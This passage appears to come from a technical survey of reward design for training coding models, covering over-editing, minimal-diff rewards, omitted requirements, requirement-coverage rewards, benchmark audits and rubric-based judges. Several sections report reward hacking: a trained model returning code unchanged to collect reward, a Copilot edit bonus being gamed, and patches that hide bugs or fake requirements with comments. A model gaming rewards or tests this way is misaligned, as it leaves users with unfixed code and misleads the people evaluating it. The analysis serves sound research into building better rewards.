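The Verilog result may overstate the improvement. Models planted the bugs in both the training and test programs, which came from the same dataset, so the trained model may have learned to recognise planted bugs. The Python test is more independent because people planted its bugs, and the improvement there is also large.

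The 80% threshold seems to matter less than the method's design suggests. When Ke and colleagues applied the penalty to every correct attempt in every group, the 7B model's pass@1 on Python was 90.7% and its fix@1 was 81.7%, practically the same as with the threshold. Making the penalty five times stronger lowered the two figures to 88.8% and 77.9%. The threshold might still help on harder tasks, where successes are rare.

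### Comparing with the developer's change

The smallest possible fix is rarely known in real projects, but their histories contain the change a developer made. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah et al., 2026) uses the size of that change to estimate how much editing a task needs. It studies what happens when one model edits code written by another. Teams often use several models, and a model might rewrite unfamiliar code in its own style.

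Researchers took functions from Rust projects, had five models write their own versions, and kept those that passed the tests. Each model then had to make the change from the developer's pull request in every version, including its own. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download, changed less when they had written the code themselves in 14 of 16 comparisons, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no such pattern. In one case, Olmo 3 7B renamed another model's variable `tmp_dir` to `td` while making an unrelated change.

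The researchers then trained Olmo 3 7B, which made the largest edits, with GRPO on 355 tasks. The reward multiplies two scores:

size = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1)

similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × model's size ÷ developer's size)

reward = similarity × execution score

The execution score gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for tests that passed before the edit, and up to 0.4 for tests of the new behaviour. Multiplying this score by similarity was supposed to keep the model from sacrificing correctness for similarity, since code that doesn't build and passes no tests gets zero however small the edit is.

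But if the model leaves the code alone and it still builds, the code earns 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for execution and almost exactly 1 for similarity, so doing nothing earns a reward of about 0.6. A perfect edit earns 0.75 if it is the same size as the developer's, but only 0.60 if it is twice that size, which is no more than doing nothing. Before training, Olmo passed all the tests on only about one task in six, so leaving the code alone would often have been its best choice.

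After training, the model returned the code unchanged in 19.94% of cases. Zhong and colleagues think it became more likely to do so when it could not work out the edit. It also tended to skip changes that looked minor, such as updating a name that the developer had changed elsewhere.

Training roughly halved the size of Olmo's edits. On functions written by Qwen3.5, the average fell from 413 characters to 233, while the share of edits that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. On tasks where both the original and the trained model succeeded, the average fell only from 93 characters to 74, so much of the overall reduction comes from tasks where at least one of them failed. The pass rate also rose on code written by the other three models, but it fell from 24.1% to 20.3% on Olmo's own code. A prompt with strict rules about what to leave alone did not consistently reduce edit size.

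*SWE-RL* (2025) rewards a model for producing a patch whose text resembles the developer's patch, without running the code. The reward therefore takes very little compute, and the trainer can use projects whose tests no longer run. It also avoids a bias towards small changes, because the model needs a large patch to match a large human one.

However, similarity to the developer's fix is a poor test of whether a patch works. If the developer fixed `total_price` by writing `total = 0`, a patch with `total = 2` would score high on similarity despite being wrong, and one with `return sum(prices)` would score low despite being correct. Excess distance also penalizes the `sum` version, but the tests would reject `total = 2`. Masud and colleagues recommend using similarity only to supplement running the code.

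### Large diffs in whole repositories

In repository work, a large diff is weaker evidence of over-editing. Goel and colleagues examined 7,660 patches by 18 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, that passed their tasks' tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. But tests made up 61% of the edits beyond the needed code, and documentation another 13%. In code alone, the median model changed slightly fewer lines than the developer.

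The researchers then split every patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, removed one block at a time, and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in a developer's. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly add features, the averages were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers.

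Tests don't cover everything a patch is meant to do, so a block of code may be useful even if the tests pass without it. A stricter check also compared how the program behaved with and without each block. Under this check, most of the developers' code that had seemed unneeded counted as needed. On SWE-bench Verified, the agents' share of needed code went from 2.3 points higher than the developers' to 4.5 points lower. Whether agents over-edit more than people therefore depends on how we decide which code is needed.

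A reward for small diffs that counted every changed line would also discourage models from writing tests. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the patched code, and the tests that the agents added detected 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files. A trainer could avoid this problem by leaving test files and documentation out of the count.

Removing everything that the tests do not require is risky too. The same researchers tried it on finished patches, using only tests that the agent could see. They removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what they removed was needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer resolved the issue. A model trained to find the smallest patch that passes might also learn to leave out needed code.

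### When the smallest change is the wrong one

A reward for small diffs can also favour a patch that hides a bug over one that fixes it. The one-line `set` patch for the membership report only hid Ann's duplicate. If the club already has both spellings on file, a complete fix must correct the import and merge the old records, which takes several more lines. When the tests check only the report, both patches pass, and the shorter one earns the higher reward. GenProg, an old repair system, produced single deletions that would also have scored well under such a reward.

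Refactoring means improving the structure of code without changing what it does, and it often needs a large diff. Flattening the nested delivery-charge function changed most of its lines and made it much easier to follow. Moving the shop's tax rates from forty functions into one table would touch all forty, so a model that always minimises the current diff would never do it, even though the next change of rate would then need only one edit.

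New features have no natural smallest version to compare with, and a diff can also be small because it omits something the user asked for. Zhu and colleagues limit their measure to local repairs for this reason. A trainer could likewise apply the edit penalty only to tasks labelled as bug fixes, or tell the model in the prompt whether the user wants a minimal change.

Rewarding larger changes does not solve the problem either. GitHub tried a similar reward, a bonus for making more separate edits, while training a model that suggests edits inside a developer's editor. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), nine versions trained with the bonus made more edits, but those edits were less often valid and less often accepted than the edits of nine versions trained without it. The developers attribute this to reward hacking and recommend removing the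 bonus.

The training results so far come from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters working on single functions, mostly with planted bugs. CROCODIL used real changes, but only to functions of 20 to 200 lines. Goel and colleagues found that agents working in whole repositories wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix and hardly any while debugging. Deleting leftover debugging code would therefore remove little of it, and training looks more promising. But the 4B model that learned to make smaller edits could repair only 7% of the real Java bugs, so it is still unclear how the same reward would affect a model capable of repository work.

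## Finding and penalising missing requirements

A patch can be small because part of the request is absent from it. Suppose the club from the earlier examples gives a model this request:

> Write `newsletter(members)`, which returns the addresses to send the newsletter to. Leave out anyone who has unsubscribed. Include each address only once, ignoring capital letters. Sort the addresses alphabetically. If nobody is left, raise our `NoRecipients` error.

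The model writes:

```python
def newsletter(members):
    emails = {m.email.lower() for m in members if m.subscribed}
    return sorted(emails)
```

The function does three of the four things correctly and has no code for the fourth. If everybody has unsubscribed, it returns an empty list, and the calling program starts a mailing with no recipients. This is a missing-requirement bug, meaning that the user asked for something the code does not implement, although the existing code may run correctly.

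### Omissions and other departures from a request

The same request could go wrong in other ways:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The function returns an empty list when it should raise the error |
| Wrong implementation | It removes duplicates before converting to lower case, so both of Ann's spellings remain |
| Misread requirement | It sorts by the members' names, not their addresses |
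| Unstated expectation | It crashes on a member who has no address on file |
| Unrequested addition | It also saves the list to a file |

Requirement fidelity means doing completely and exactly what the user asked, so both the missing error and the extra file reduce it. The crash is harder to classify because the user didn't mention members without an address, but most developers would expect the function to handle them.

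In practice the categories overlap. The labelling rules in *The Verification Horizon* define an omission as requested content that the model left out, but one of their examples is a user asking whether the assistant forgot to add a database index, with no sign that the user had requested one. The label also depends on how finely the labeller divides the request. If "cancel the booking and refund the customer" counts as one requirement, code that cancels without a refund implements it wrongly, but if it counts as two, the code omits the second.

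### Why the tests still pass

Tests can't catch a missing behaviour that nobody wrote a test for. Suppose the club has three tests for `newsletter`, one each for unsubscribed members, duplicates and sorting. If all three pass, the function earns the full test reward, even if it lacks another required behaviour.

Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, give the example of a function that averages the integers from n to m and returns the result in binary. It should return −1 if n is greater than m, but a faulty version like this one has no such check:

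```python
def average_in_binary(n, m):
    total = sum(range(n, m + 1))
    count = m - n + 1
    return bin(round(total / count))
```

One ordinary test, such as the average from 1 to 5, runs every line. A test with n = 7 and m = 5 would expose the bug, but it runs no additional lines, so a code coverage tool would treat it as redundant. Code coverage measures only which existing code the tests run, so it can't detect missing code.

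The other quality rewards can increase the incentive to omit requirements. The complete `newsletter` needs two more lines, one of them a branch, so it has a larger diff and higher complexity. A static analyser finds nothing wrong with the incomplete version.

### How often models leave something out

Estimates of how often coding assistants miss requirements vary widely because researchers count different things. The Qwen team had a model label more than half a million rounds of conversation between software engineers and a coding assistant. After the opening request, 20.0% of the engineers' messages criticised the assistant's work. The model classed 8.9% of these complaints as omissions, 56.6% as errors in execution, 21.1% as misunderstandings and 6.3% as actions beyond the request. About one follow-up message in 56 therefore pointed out an omission.

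The true rate is probably higher. Each complaint gets only one label, and errors and misunderstandings take priority over omissions, so some omissions aren't counted. Users also can't complain about an omission they haven't noticed. For example, `newsletter` would work normally until it had no subscribers.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, looked for omissions in the reasoning that models write before their code. They classified the problems in the reasoning behind 813 programs that failed their tests, written by three models from around the start of 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). Unclear requests and missing context accounted for 53.6% of the problems, missed implicit requirements (such as handling an unusual input) for about 24%, and misunderstood explicit requirements for about 14%.

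The last group includes reasoning that contradicts the request as well as reasoning that ignores part of it. Overlooking a key piece of stated information was much rarer. Zhang and colleagues found no cases in tasks that asked for a single function, and in tasks that added a feature to a repository it made up 2% to 6% of the problems, depending on the model. But they may have counted some omissions in other categories. One request said to create any needed directories before writing a file, and the model's plan skipped that step. They present this as a failure to understand an implicit requirement, although the request states it. They also found that a model sometimes plans a step correctly and then leaves it out of the code, which would not show up in a study of reasoning alone.

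### Tracing each requirement to code and tests

To find an omission systematically, somebody has to start from the request:

1. Split the request into items that can each be true or false of the finished program.
2. For each item, find the code that implements it.
3. For each item, find a test that would fail without that code.
4. Flag every item that lacks either link.
5. Write a test for each flagged item and run it.

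For `newsletter`, the first three steps give:

| Requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out unsubscribed members | `if m.subscribed` | One subscribed member, one not |
| Include each address once, ignoring capitals | `m.email.lower()` in a set | `Ann@x.org` and `ann@x.org` |
| Sort alphabetically | `sorted(emails)` | Two addresses in the wrong order |
| Raise an error if nobody is left | None | None |

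The last row has neither link. An item with code but no test may still work, so the flag alone doesn't prove that there is a bug. The fifth step settles the question:

```python
def test_nobody_left():
    with pytest.raises(NoRecipients):
        newsletter([])
```

This test fails on the model's version and passes once the model adds the missing check.

Each step is harder on a real project. Requests are often ambiguous about who should do what. *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a login specification that calls for checking that the username and password have at least five characters, without specifying whether the user or the system should do this. The paper's system of five cooperating agents first rewrites each sentence with an explicit subject, such as "the system checks". One agent then maintains a graph linking the requirements to design diagrams and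 code, to flag requirements that no code implements.

The researchers tested TraceDev on 125 use cases, which are structured descriptions of how a program should respond to its users. One, for a tourism system, required an agency to have logged in before it could edit a heritage site. ChatDev, an earlier system of agents, wrote code that followed the main sequence of events but never checked the login. On the tourism use cases, TraceDev's programs covered 71.7% of the required content, compared with about 47% for ChatDev and 41% for another system, MetaGPT. TraceDev's programs worked correctly in 53.6% of the tourism cases and 56.8% of a second set. The comparison is between whole systems, so the graph may account for only part of the difference.

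Another way to link requirements to code is to hide part of the request and see whether a model can reconstruct it from the program. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM*, do this in a prompting method called REA-Coder. If the last sentence of the newsletter request were hidden, a model could infer from the complete function that an empty list should raise an error, but from the incomplete one it would probably infer that the user wanted an empty list. REA-Coder compares the reconstruction with the original and feeds any differences into another attempt.

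The method improved results on five sets of programming-contest problems by 8% to 30% on average. But it reconstructs the request only when the program fails the public tests, and it stops as soon as they pass, so it would accept the incomplete `newsletter` at once. A trainer who wanted to find untested omissions would have to run the reconstruction on passing programs too.

### Linking requirements to tests

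Tambon and colleagues' prompt coverage handles the third step. A parser splits the request into requirements. A language model then estimates how likely it is that a particular test follows from the request. Next, the method increases the model's attention to one requirement, which gives that sentence more influence on the output, and the model makes the estimate again. If the test checks that requirement, the extra attention should make the model more confident:

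requirement is covered if: surprise with extra attention − ordinary surprise < τ

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "yes, this test follows". If the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.75, surprise falls from 0.51 to 0.29, a change of −0.22. The threshold τ is zero or slightly negative, and the researchers tuned it on a few examples because changing the attention also causes random variation. The prompt coverage of a test suite is the share of requirements that at least one test covers. This measure doesn't depend on the code, so it can flag behaviour that the code lacks.

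To test whether this helps find bugs, Tambon and colleagues collected programs with faults that a random selection of tests had missed. They had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, write more tests. In one condition they told it which requirements had no test, and in the other they gave it the faulty program and the lines that no test had run. A fault counted as detected if a new test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

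| Problems | Faults | Detected, guided by requirements | Detected, guided by code lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 88 | 43 (48.9%) | 16 (18.2%) |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 68 | 39 (57.4%) | 16 (23.5%) |

These detection rates cover all kinds of faults, not only omissions. The comparison may also slightly favour the requirements, because a model given a faulty program might copy the program's mistakes into the tests.

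The method still missed about half of the faults. On HumanEval+, the new tests made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one in 81 of 88 cases, but a test rejected the faulty program and accepted the correct one in only 43 of them. Most of the misses therefore came from tests that triggered the fault but expected the wrong result or checked too little. A stronger model would probably write better tests.

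The links also seem noisy. With three tests per problem, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detecting a HumanEval+ fault by 39 percentage points when the links came from Qwen2.5-Coder, but by only 15 points when they came from Gemma 3. The researchers did not check the links against human judgements, so it is unclear how often a "covered" requirement really has a test. The method also needs access to a model's internal attention, which developers of closed models do not provide.

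### Writing the missing test

The fifth step, writing a test from a requirement, is difficult even for current agents. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Req2Test-Bench, a set of 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects, each paired with the test the developers wrote for it. Each requirement describes a situation, an action and the expected outcome. The agent sees the requirement and parts of the project, but not the code that implements the behaviour, so it can't copy what the program does.

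A generated test must first pass on the real program. The researchers then plant small faults in the program and call the test behaviourally adequate if it catches every fault that the developers' test catches. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote a passing test for 82.8% of requirements but an adequate one for only 33.8%. About three in five of its passing tests therefore missed at least one fault that the developers' test caught.

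More compute didn't fix this. Replacing the DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol multiplied the cost by 4.9 and lowered the share of adequate tests to 31.3%. Choosing the best of three attempts would raise the share by about 9 or 10 points, but someone would have to know which one that was. Of the tests that passed but were inadequate, 90% to 99% fell short where the requirement didn't fully specify the starting situation or the expected result. A stated requirement such as "if nobody is left, raise our `NoRecipients` error" should be easier to test, because it specifies both.

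The adequacy standard may be somewhat harsh, since a developer's test can check details that aren't in the requirement. Even so, the results are a serious problem for automatic rewards, because a test with the wrong expected result would penalise a complete program, and a weak test would count a partly handled requirement as met.

### Turning coverage into a reward

Once each requirement has a reliable check, a trainer can combine the results in several ways:

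share met = requirements met ÷ all requirements

all-or-nothing = 1 if the program meets every requirement, otherwise 0

weighted = 0 if a mandatory requirement is unmet, otherwise the total weight of the other requirements met

For the newsletter, the club might decide that writing to people who have unsubscribed is unacceptable and make that requirement mandatory. Suppose the others have weights of 0.5 for removing duplicates, 0.3 for the error and 0.2 for sorting. Four attempts, three of which each leave out one requirement, would get these rewards:

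| Attempt | Share met | All-or-nothing | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No error when nobody is left | 0.75 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Unsorted addresses | 0.75 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Includes unsubscribed members | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The share penalises unsorted addresses and unwanted emails equally. With GRPO, it produces the same advantages here as the all-or-nothing reward, although it looks more lenient. Under both rewards, the complete attempt gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

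The weighted reward gives advantages of +1.00, +0.20, +0.46 and −1.66. Training would strongly discourage writing to unsubscribed members, but it would also encourage the two attempts with smaller omissions, because the mandatory failure lowers the group's mean to 0.625. A model could learn to meet the mandatory items and neglect the others.

The all-or-nothing reward never encourages an incomplete program. But like the binary test reward, it gives no signal when every attempt fails, and it is very sensitive to mistakes in the checks. If each check is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a complete program with four requirements gets full marks 81% of the time, and one with twenty requirements only 36%. The share of checks passed would average 0.95 in both cases.

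The share of requirements met can still rank incomplete attempts, but rewarding it may not produce a better model, since the pass-rate reward for tests mostly did no better than the binary one. Requirements might work better than tests because several tests often check the same behaviour, while each requirement should add something different. The share also depends on how the request is split. If sorting becomes three items (letters, digits and symbols), it counts three times as much as the single item for the error.

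GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that some attempts already show, so none of these rewards helps if every attempt at `newsletter` omits the error. The trainer would first need to get some attempts that include it, perhaps by adding the checklist to the prompt.

A severity scale is another option. The Qwen team uses one to analyse omissions in its agents' work, with scores from 4 (no apparent problem) to 0. These are three of its criteria, in shortened form:

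| What the judge examines | Score of 4 | Score of 2 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, links, commands and instructions | All present | User must ask follow-up questions | Nothing usable |
| Boundary cases that are obvious or that the user named | Sufficient coverage | Average coverage | Gaps make the result unusable |
| Checks the user asked for | Critical paths covered | Only the normal case | No checks, but the agent claims there were |

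Unlike a plain share, the scale takes account of consequences. But "average coverage" is vague, and the criteria are the same for every task. A judge who never lists the task's requirements could overlook the missing `NoRecipients` error, just as the model did. The scale seems more useful for deciding how serious an omission is after a checklist has found it.

### What a coverage reward might encourage

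If a checker only reads the code, a model could satisfy it by making each requirement look present. For example, the model could claim in a comment that the function raises `NoRecipients`, or write the check in a helper that nothing calls. Running a test for each requirement would catch both. The model being trained also shouldn't write its own checklist of requirements, because it could leave out difficult ones. The trainer can prepare one checklist per task before training starts and use it for all of that task's rollouts.

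Rewarding coverage alone doesn't discourage unrequested additions, such as the extra validation and fallbacks in over-edited patches. If the checklist might contain hidden items, a model could raise its expected reward by adding every feature a user might want. A trainer therefore needs another check for code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. That check should avoid penalising necessary helper functions and new tests, which the request may not mention either.

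The closest training evidence comes from the Qwen team's work on building whole repositories from a written specification. An agent splits the specification into a checklist, examines the program and reports the share of items that pass. It also gives an overall score, because some items matter more than others. The team compared both numbers with the original project's test results on 104 tasks.

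The team states that the overall score consistently correlated better with the tests than the share of items did, but its results are mixed. The share of items correlated better under three of the five versions of the agent's instructions. Under the second version, for example, its correlation was 0.623, compared with 0.525 for the overall score. Under the fourth version, which the team adopted, the overall score correlated better for all four models tried as the judge. The choice between the two measures may therefore depend on how the judge works.

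The team fine-tuned a model only on programs with an overall score of at least 8. The model's result rose from 11.4 to 23.5, compared with 21.6 after training on the same number of randomly chosen programs. Training on all 19,050 programs, about twice as many, gave 24.8. The filter helped, but it selected programs by overall score rather than by the share of requirements met, and the experiment didn't measure whether the trained model left out fewer requirements.

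So this evidence does not establish that rewarding requirement coverage reduces omissions. To test that claim, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in the coverage reward, then count omissions on new tasks using checklists written by people who had no part in the training. They should also count unrequested additions.

### When the request and the tests disagree

The methods above assume that the request states what the user wants and that the tests check it. Tasks from project histories often meet neither condition. The Qwen team found one task where the whole request was "do-while loop", but the tests also required support for an unrelated operator. Another request referred to comments in a private Slack channel. In a third task, the tests required a message containing the original developer's spelling mistake.

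Tests that check for requirements not in the request can reject correct code, so a model has to guess those hidden details to earn the reward. Code that omits a requested feature can still earn the reward if no test covers that feature.

To filter out such tasks, the Qwen team built an agent that reads the request, explores the repository and inspects the tests. It judges whether the request is clear enough for a reasonable attempt, and whether the tests match the request or are stricter or more lenient than it. The team compared the agent's verdicts with human labels. Precision is the share of tasks the agent approved that people also approved, and recall is the share of good tasks that it recognised.

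| Information given to the judge | Clear request: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Request, repository and tests | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Plus examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| Plus examples and the known correct patch | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

The judge identifies unclear requests well. It is less accurate on the tests, because it has to infer from the code what they check. In the last version, about a quarter of the tasks it approved had tests that did not match the request. The team notes that this version has the best balance of precision and recall. If tasks are plentiful, the version with only examples may be the better filter, since rejecting a good task does less harm than keeping a bad one that corrupts the reward.

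The team trained one model on filtered tasks and another on unfiltered tasks. The first did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about as well on SWE-bench Verified, though the team gives no figures for the gains. The team also found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely to be faulty. A trainer who treats these tasks as merely difficult would waste attempts on requests that no model could satisfy except by luck.

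### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Even widely used benchmarks have this problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one review, agents examined the repositories and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were found to be broken (34.1%).

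Two of the four main faults concern details that the request does not state. Overly strict tests require a particular implementation, so they reject other working solutions. Underspecified requests omit behaviour that the tests require and that a developer could not reasonably infer. The other two faults are misleading requests, which point the model towards the wrong behaviour, and low test coverage, which lets incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the benchmark may contain other faults that the filter missed.

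OpenAI also notes that the best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with that top score fails only 19.7% of the tasks, which is fewer than either count of broken ones. It must therefore have passed tasks that the agent review called broken, amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Low test coverage can't explain all of these passes, because the review found it was the main problem in only 4.1%. The model may have passed some of the others by correctly guessing an unstated detail or by remembering the original project.

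A high score on such tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model follows requests faithfully. The same flaws would be worse in training, because the model would learn from every lucky guess. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use SWE-bench Pro and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically for testing models. The flaws also make the Qwen team's improvement on SWE-bench Pro harder to interpret.

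### Asking instead of guessing

A model can find some details missing from a request in the project itself. OpenAI's reviewing agents searched nearby code and project conventions before they called a request underspecified, and a coding model should do the same before asking the user. Other details matter too little to justify a question. The newsletter request doesn't specify whether to return `Ann@x.org` or `ann@x.org`. Either will normally reach Ann, so the model can choose one and mention its choice.

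Now suppose each member's record has two fields, `subscribed` and `consented`, and nothing in the project explains the difference. The model should ask the user, because a wrong guess could send email to people who refused it and a question takes a few seconds to answer.

The Qwen team's scoring scale for misunderstandings penalises an agent for guessing when a request is ambiguous and for repeatedly asking about a clear one. Users in the team's data complained about assistants that kept stopping, and one told the assistant not to wait for a reply. The scale gives its lowest score to an agent that ignores the user's explicit instructions about when to ask.

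Ordinary training on repository tasks gives a model no reason to ask, because nobody is there to answer. If the model stops with a question, it submits no patch and gets a reward of zero. Guessing between the two fields would succeed about half the time, for an average reward of about 0.5.

A trainer could change this by letting a second model answer questions from a fuller version of the request. If a correct program scores 1 and each question subtracts 0.1, asking one question that leads to a correct program scores 0.9. The model would then score higher on average by asking whenever its chance of guessing correctly is below 90%. A larger penalty would make it ask less often. The second model would have to answer only what a real user could, or the model being trained might learn to ask what the hidden tests contain.

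## Rubrics and model judges as graders of code quality

Some faults in code are easy to describe but hard to detect with a test or a formula. One example is the `clean_address` function, which duplicated the membership program's `normalize_email`. A reviewer who knew the project would have objected at once. A language model can also read the project, so some trainers now use one to judge code quality.

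If a model judge is told only to score a patch out of ten, its standard for good code may change from one patch to the next. Trainers therefore usually give it a rubric, which is a list of explicit and often weighted criteria.

### From a judge's answers to a reward

Suppose the complaint is that Ann appears twice in the membership report. A maintainer writes four criteria for the fix, and a judge grades three patches that all pass the tests. The first patch applies `set` to the names in the report. The other two clean up the email address during the import, one with a new `clean_address` function and one with the existing `normalize_email`.

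| Criterion | Weight | `set` | `clean_address` | `normalize_email` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores two spellings of an address as one member | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps two different members called Ann apart | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the project's existing function for cleaning addresses | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Leaves unrelated code alone | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The simplest way to combine the answers is a weighted share:

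score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

The three patches score 0.11, 0.78 and 1.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, call this explicit aggregation. They compare it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall score. They used both as rewards in GRPO, on medical and science questions. Their best version used implicit aggregation. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, it improved results by up to 31% relative to training with a judge that rated answers without a rubric.

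Implicit aggregation lets the judge consider how the criteria relate to one another. The `set` patch earns a point above for leaving unrelated code alone, but that is worth little when the patch doesn't fix the bug, and a judge giving an overall score could ignore it. However, explicit aggregation lets a trainer inspect the score item by item and correct a bad weight, which an overall score doesn't allow. The experiments did not involve code, where some criteria are absolute requirements, such as leaving unsubscribed members out of the newsletter.

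The result also depends on what the judge is given. If it gets only the patch, it has no way to find out that `normalize_email` exists unless the rubric mentions it. With access to the repository, it could search for the function. If it could only use the running program, it could check that Ann appears once in the report, but not which function cleaned up her address.

### Reading the repository before writing the rubric

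A maintainer can't write criteria for every one of thousands of training tasks. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, gave this job to a coding agent. The agent, which runs Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the issue and explores the repository. It cannot see the hidden tests, the developer's fix or the project's history. It then writes 13 to 26 criteria in four groups:

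- File change: the edits are small, local and sufficient.
- Specification: the patch does what the issue asks.
- Integrity: the patch does not weaken tests, rename things en masse or add needless dependencies.
- Runtime: the code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. A second model, GPT-5, reads the issue, the rubric and the patch, then answers yes or no for each criterion. The score is the weighted share of yes answers. GPT-5 doesn't run any code. It also doesn't see the coding model's reasoning, because this can sway a judge.

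The researchers used the scores only to select patches, not to train the model that writes them. Two models each made 16 attempts at every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and each method picked one attempt per problem. The table gives the share of problems where the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
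| Most similar to the other attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Model judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric achieved 63% of the possible improvement over a random choice for the first model and 56% for the second. Its lead over the judge without a rubric was only about four points, and the 54.2% has a margin of error of 2.2 points. But the rubric was ahead on both models, and all the methods chose from the same attempts, so the comparison is more reliable than that margin suggests.

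Results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points when Sonnet wrote its rubrics from the issue alone, without access to the repository, so on Qwen3-32B the judge did slightly worse with a rubric than without one. Which model wrote the rubric mattered more. For Qwen3-Coder's attempts, rubrics by the best writers reached about 54%, but those by Qwen3-32B reached only about 43%, not far above a random choice.

The rubric scores mostly agree with the tests. The paper reports a ROC-AUC of 0.886, which means that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time. Patches that pass the tests but score badly are more interesting for rewarding quality. In one such case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed while saving a figure because an object it needed was missing. Qwen3-32B's patch returned a box of size zero whenever this happened. Like the `set` patch,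 it stops the crash without fixing the cause.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine such disagreements in a sample of 100 problems. It classed 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, mostly because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. It classed the other 46% as of little use, for example because the criterion required one particular fix or repeated another criterion. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so it was partly checking its own work, and people might class more or fewer of the objections as useful. Even if these figures are right, a reward based on these criteria would penalise good patches nearly as often as it detected faults that the tests missed.

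Access to the repository helps the method succeed, but it also contributes to this problem. One criterion written with that access requires a change to a named class in a named file. A judge can check this reliably, but it will reject a patch that correctly fixes the bug elsewhere.

Rubric grading is cheap enough for training. A rubric costs about $0.25 per task, and grading a patch costs $0.003. A training step with 32 tasks and 512 rollouts would cost about $8 for reusable rubrics and $1.50 for grading. By comparison, giving an agent a follow-up task for each rollout would cost about $230.

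The judge is also fairly consistent. When it graded the same items five times, its answer varied on 2% of those written by Sonnet and 9% of those written by Qwen3-32B. But Sonnet's rubrics average more than 20 items, so if the variations are independent, about a third of them contain at least one unstable item. In a group of equally good patches, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify a single random "no" into a heavy penalty.

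### Selecting a patch and training on its score

A judge that selects patches well may still be a poor source of rewards. Selection depends only on which patch gets the top score, while training uses every score in the group. Suppose a model makes four attempts, two of which work, and two judges grade them:

| Attempt | Judge A | Advantage | Judge B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.00 |
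| Works | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.1 | −1.67 |
| Broken | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.7 | +0.33 |
| Broken | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.7 | +0.33 |

Both judges select the same working patch. With judge B, however, training would discourage the other working attempt and encourage both broken ones.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found this difference while developing *SWE-RM*, a model trained to score a coding agent's attempts without running code. Two scorers that were almost equally good at selecting attempts gave very different results in reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that a scorer used for training must also separate good attempts from bad ones across the full range of scores, and that its scores should match the real chance of success.

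Using SWE-RM to select answers raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that Qwen3-Coder-Flash solved from 51.6% to 62.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-Max's share from 67.0% to 74.6%. Using it as a reward also improved reinforcement learning. But SWE-RM is designed to predict whether an attempt resolves the issue, so these gains don't show that a learned scorer can make code more maintainable.

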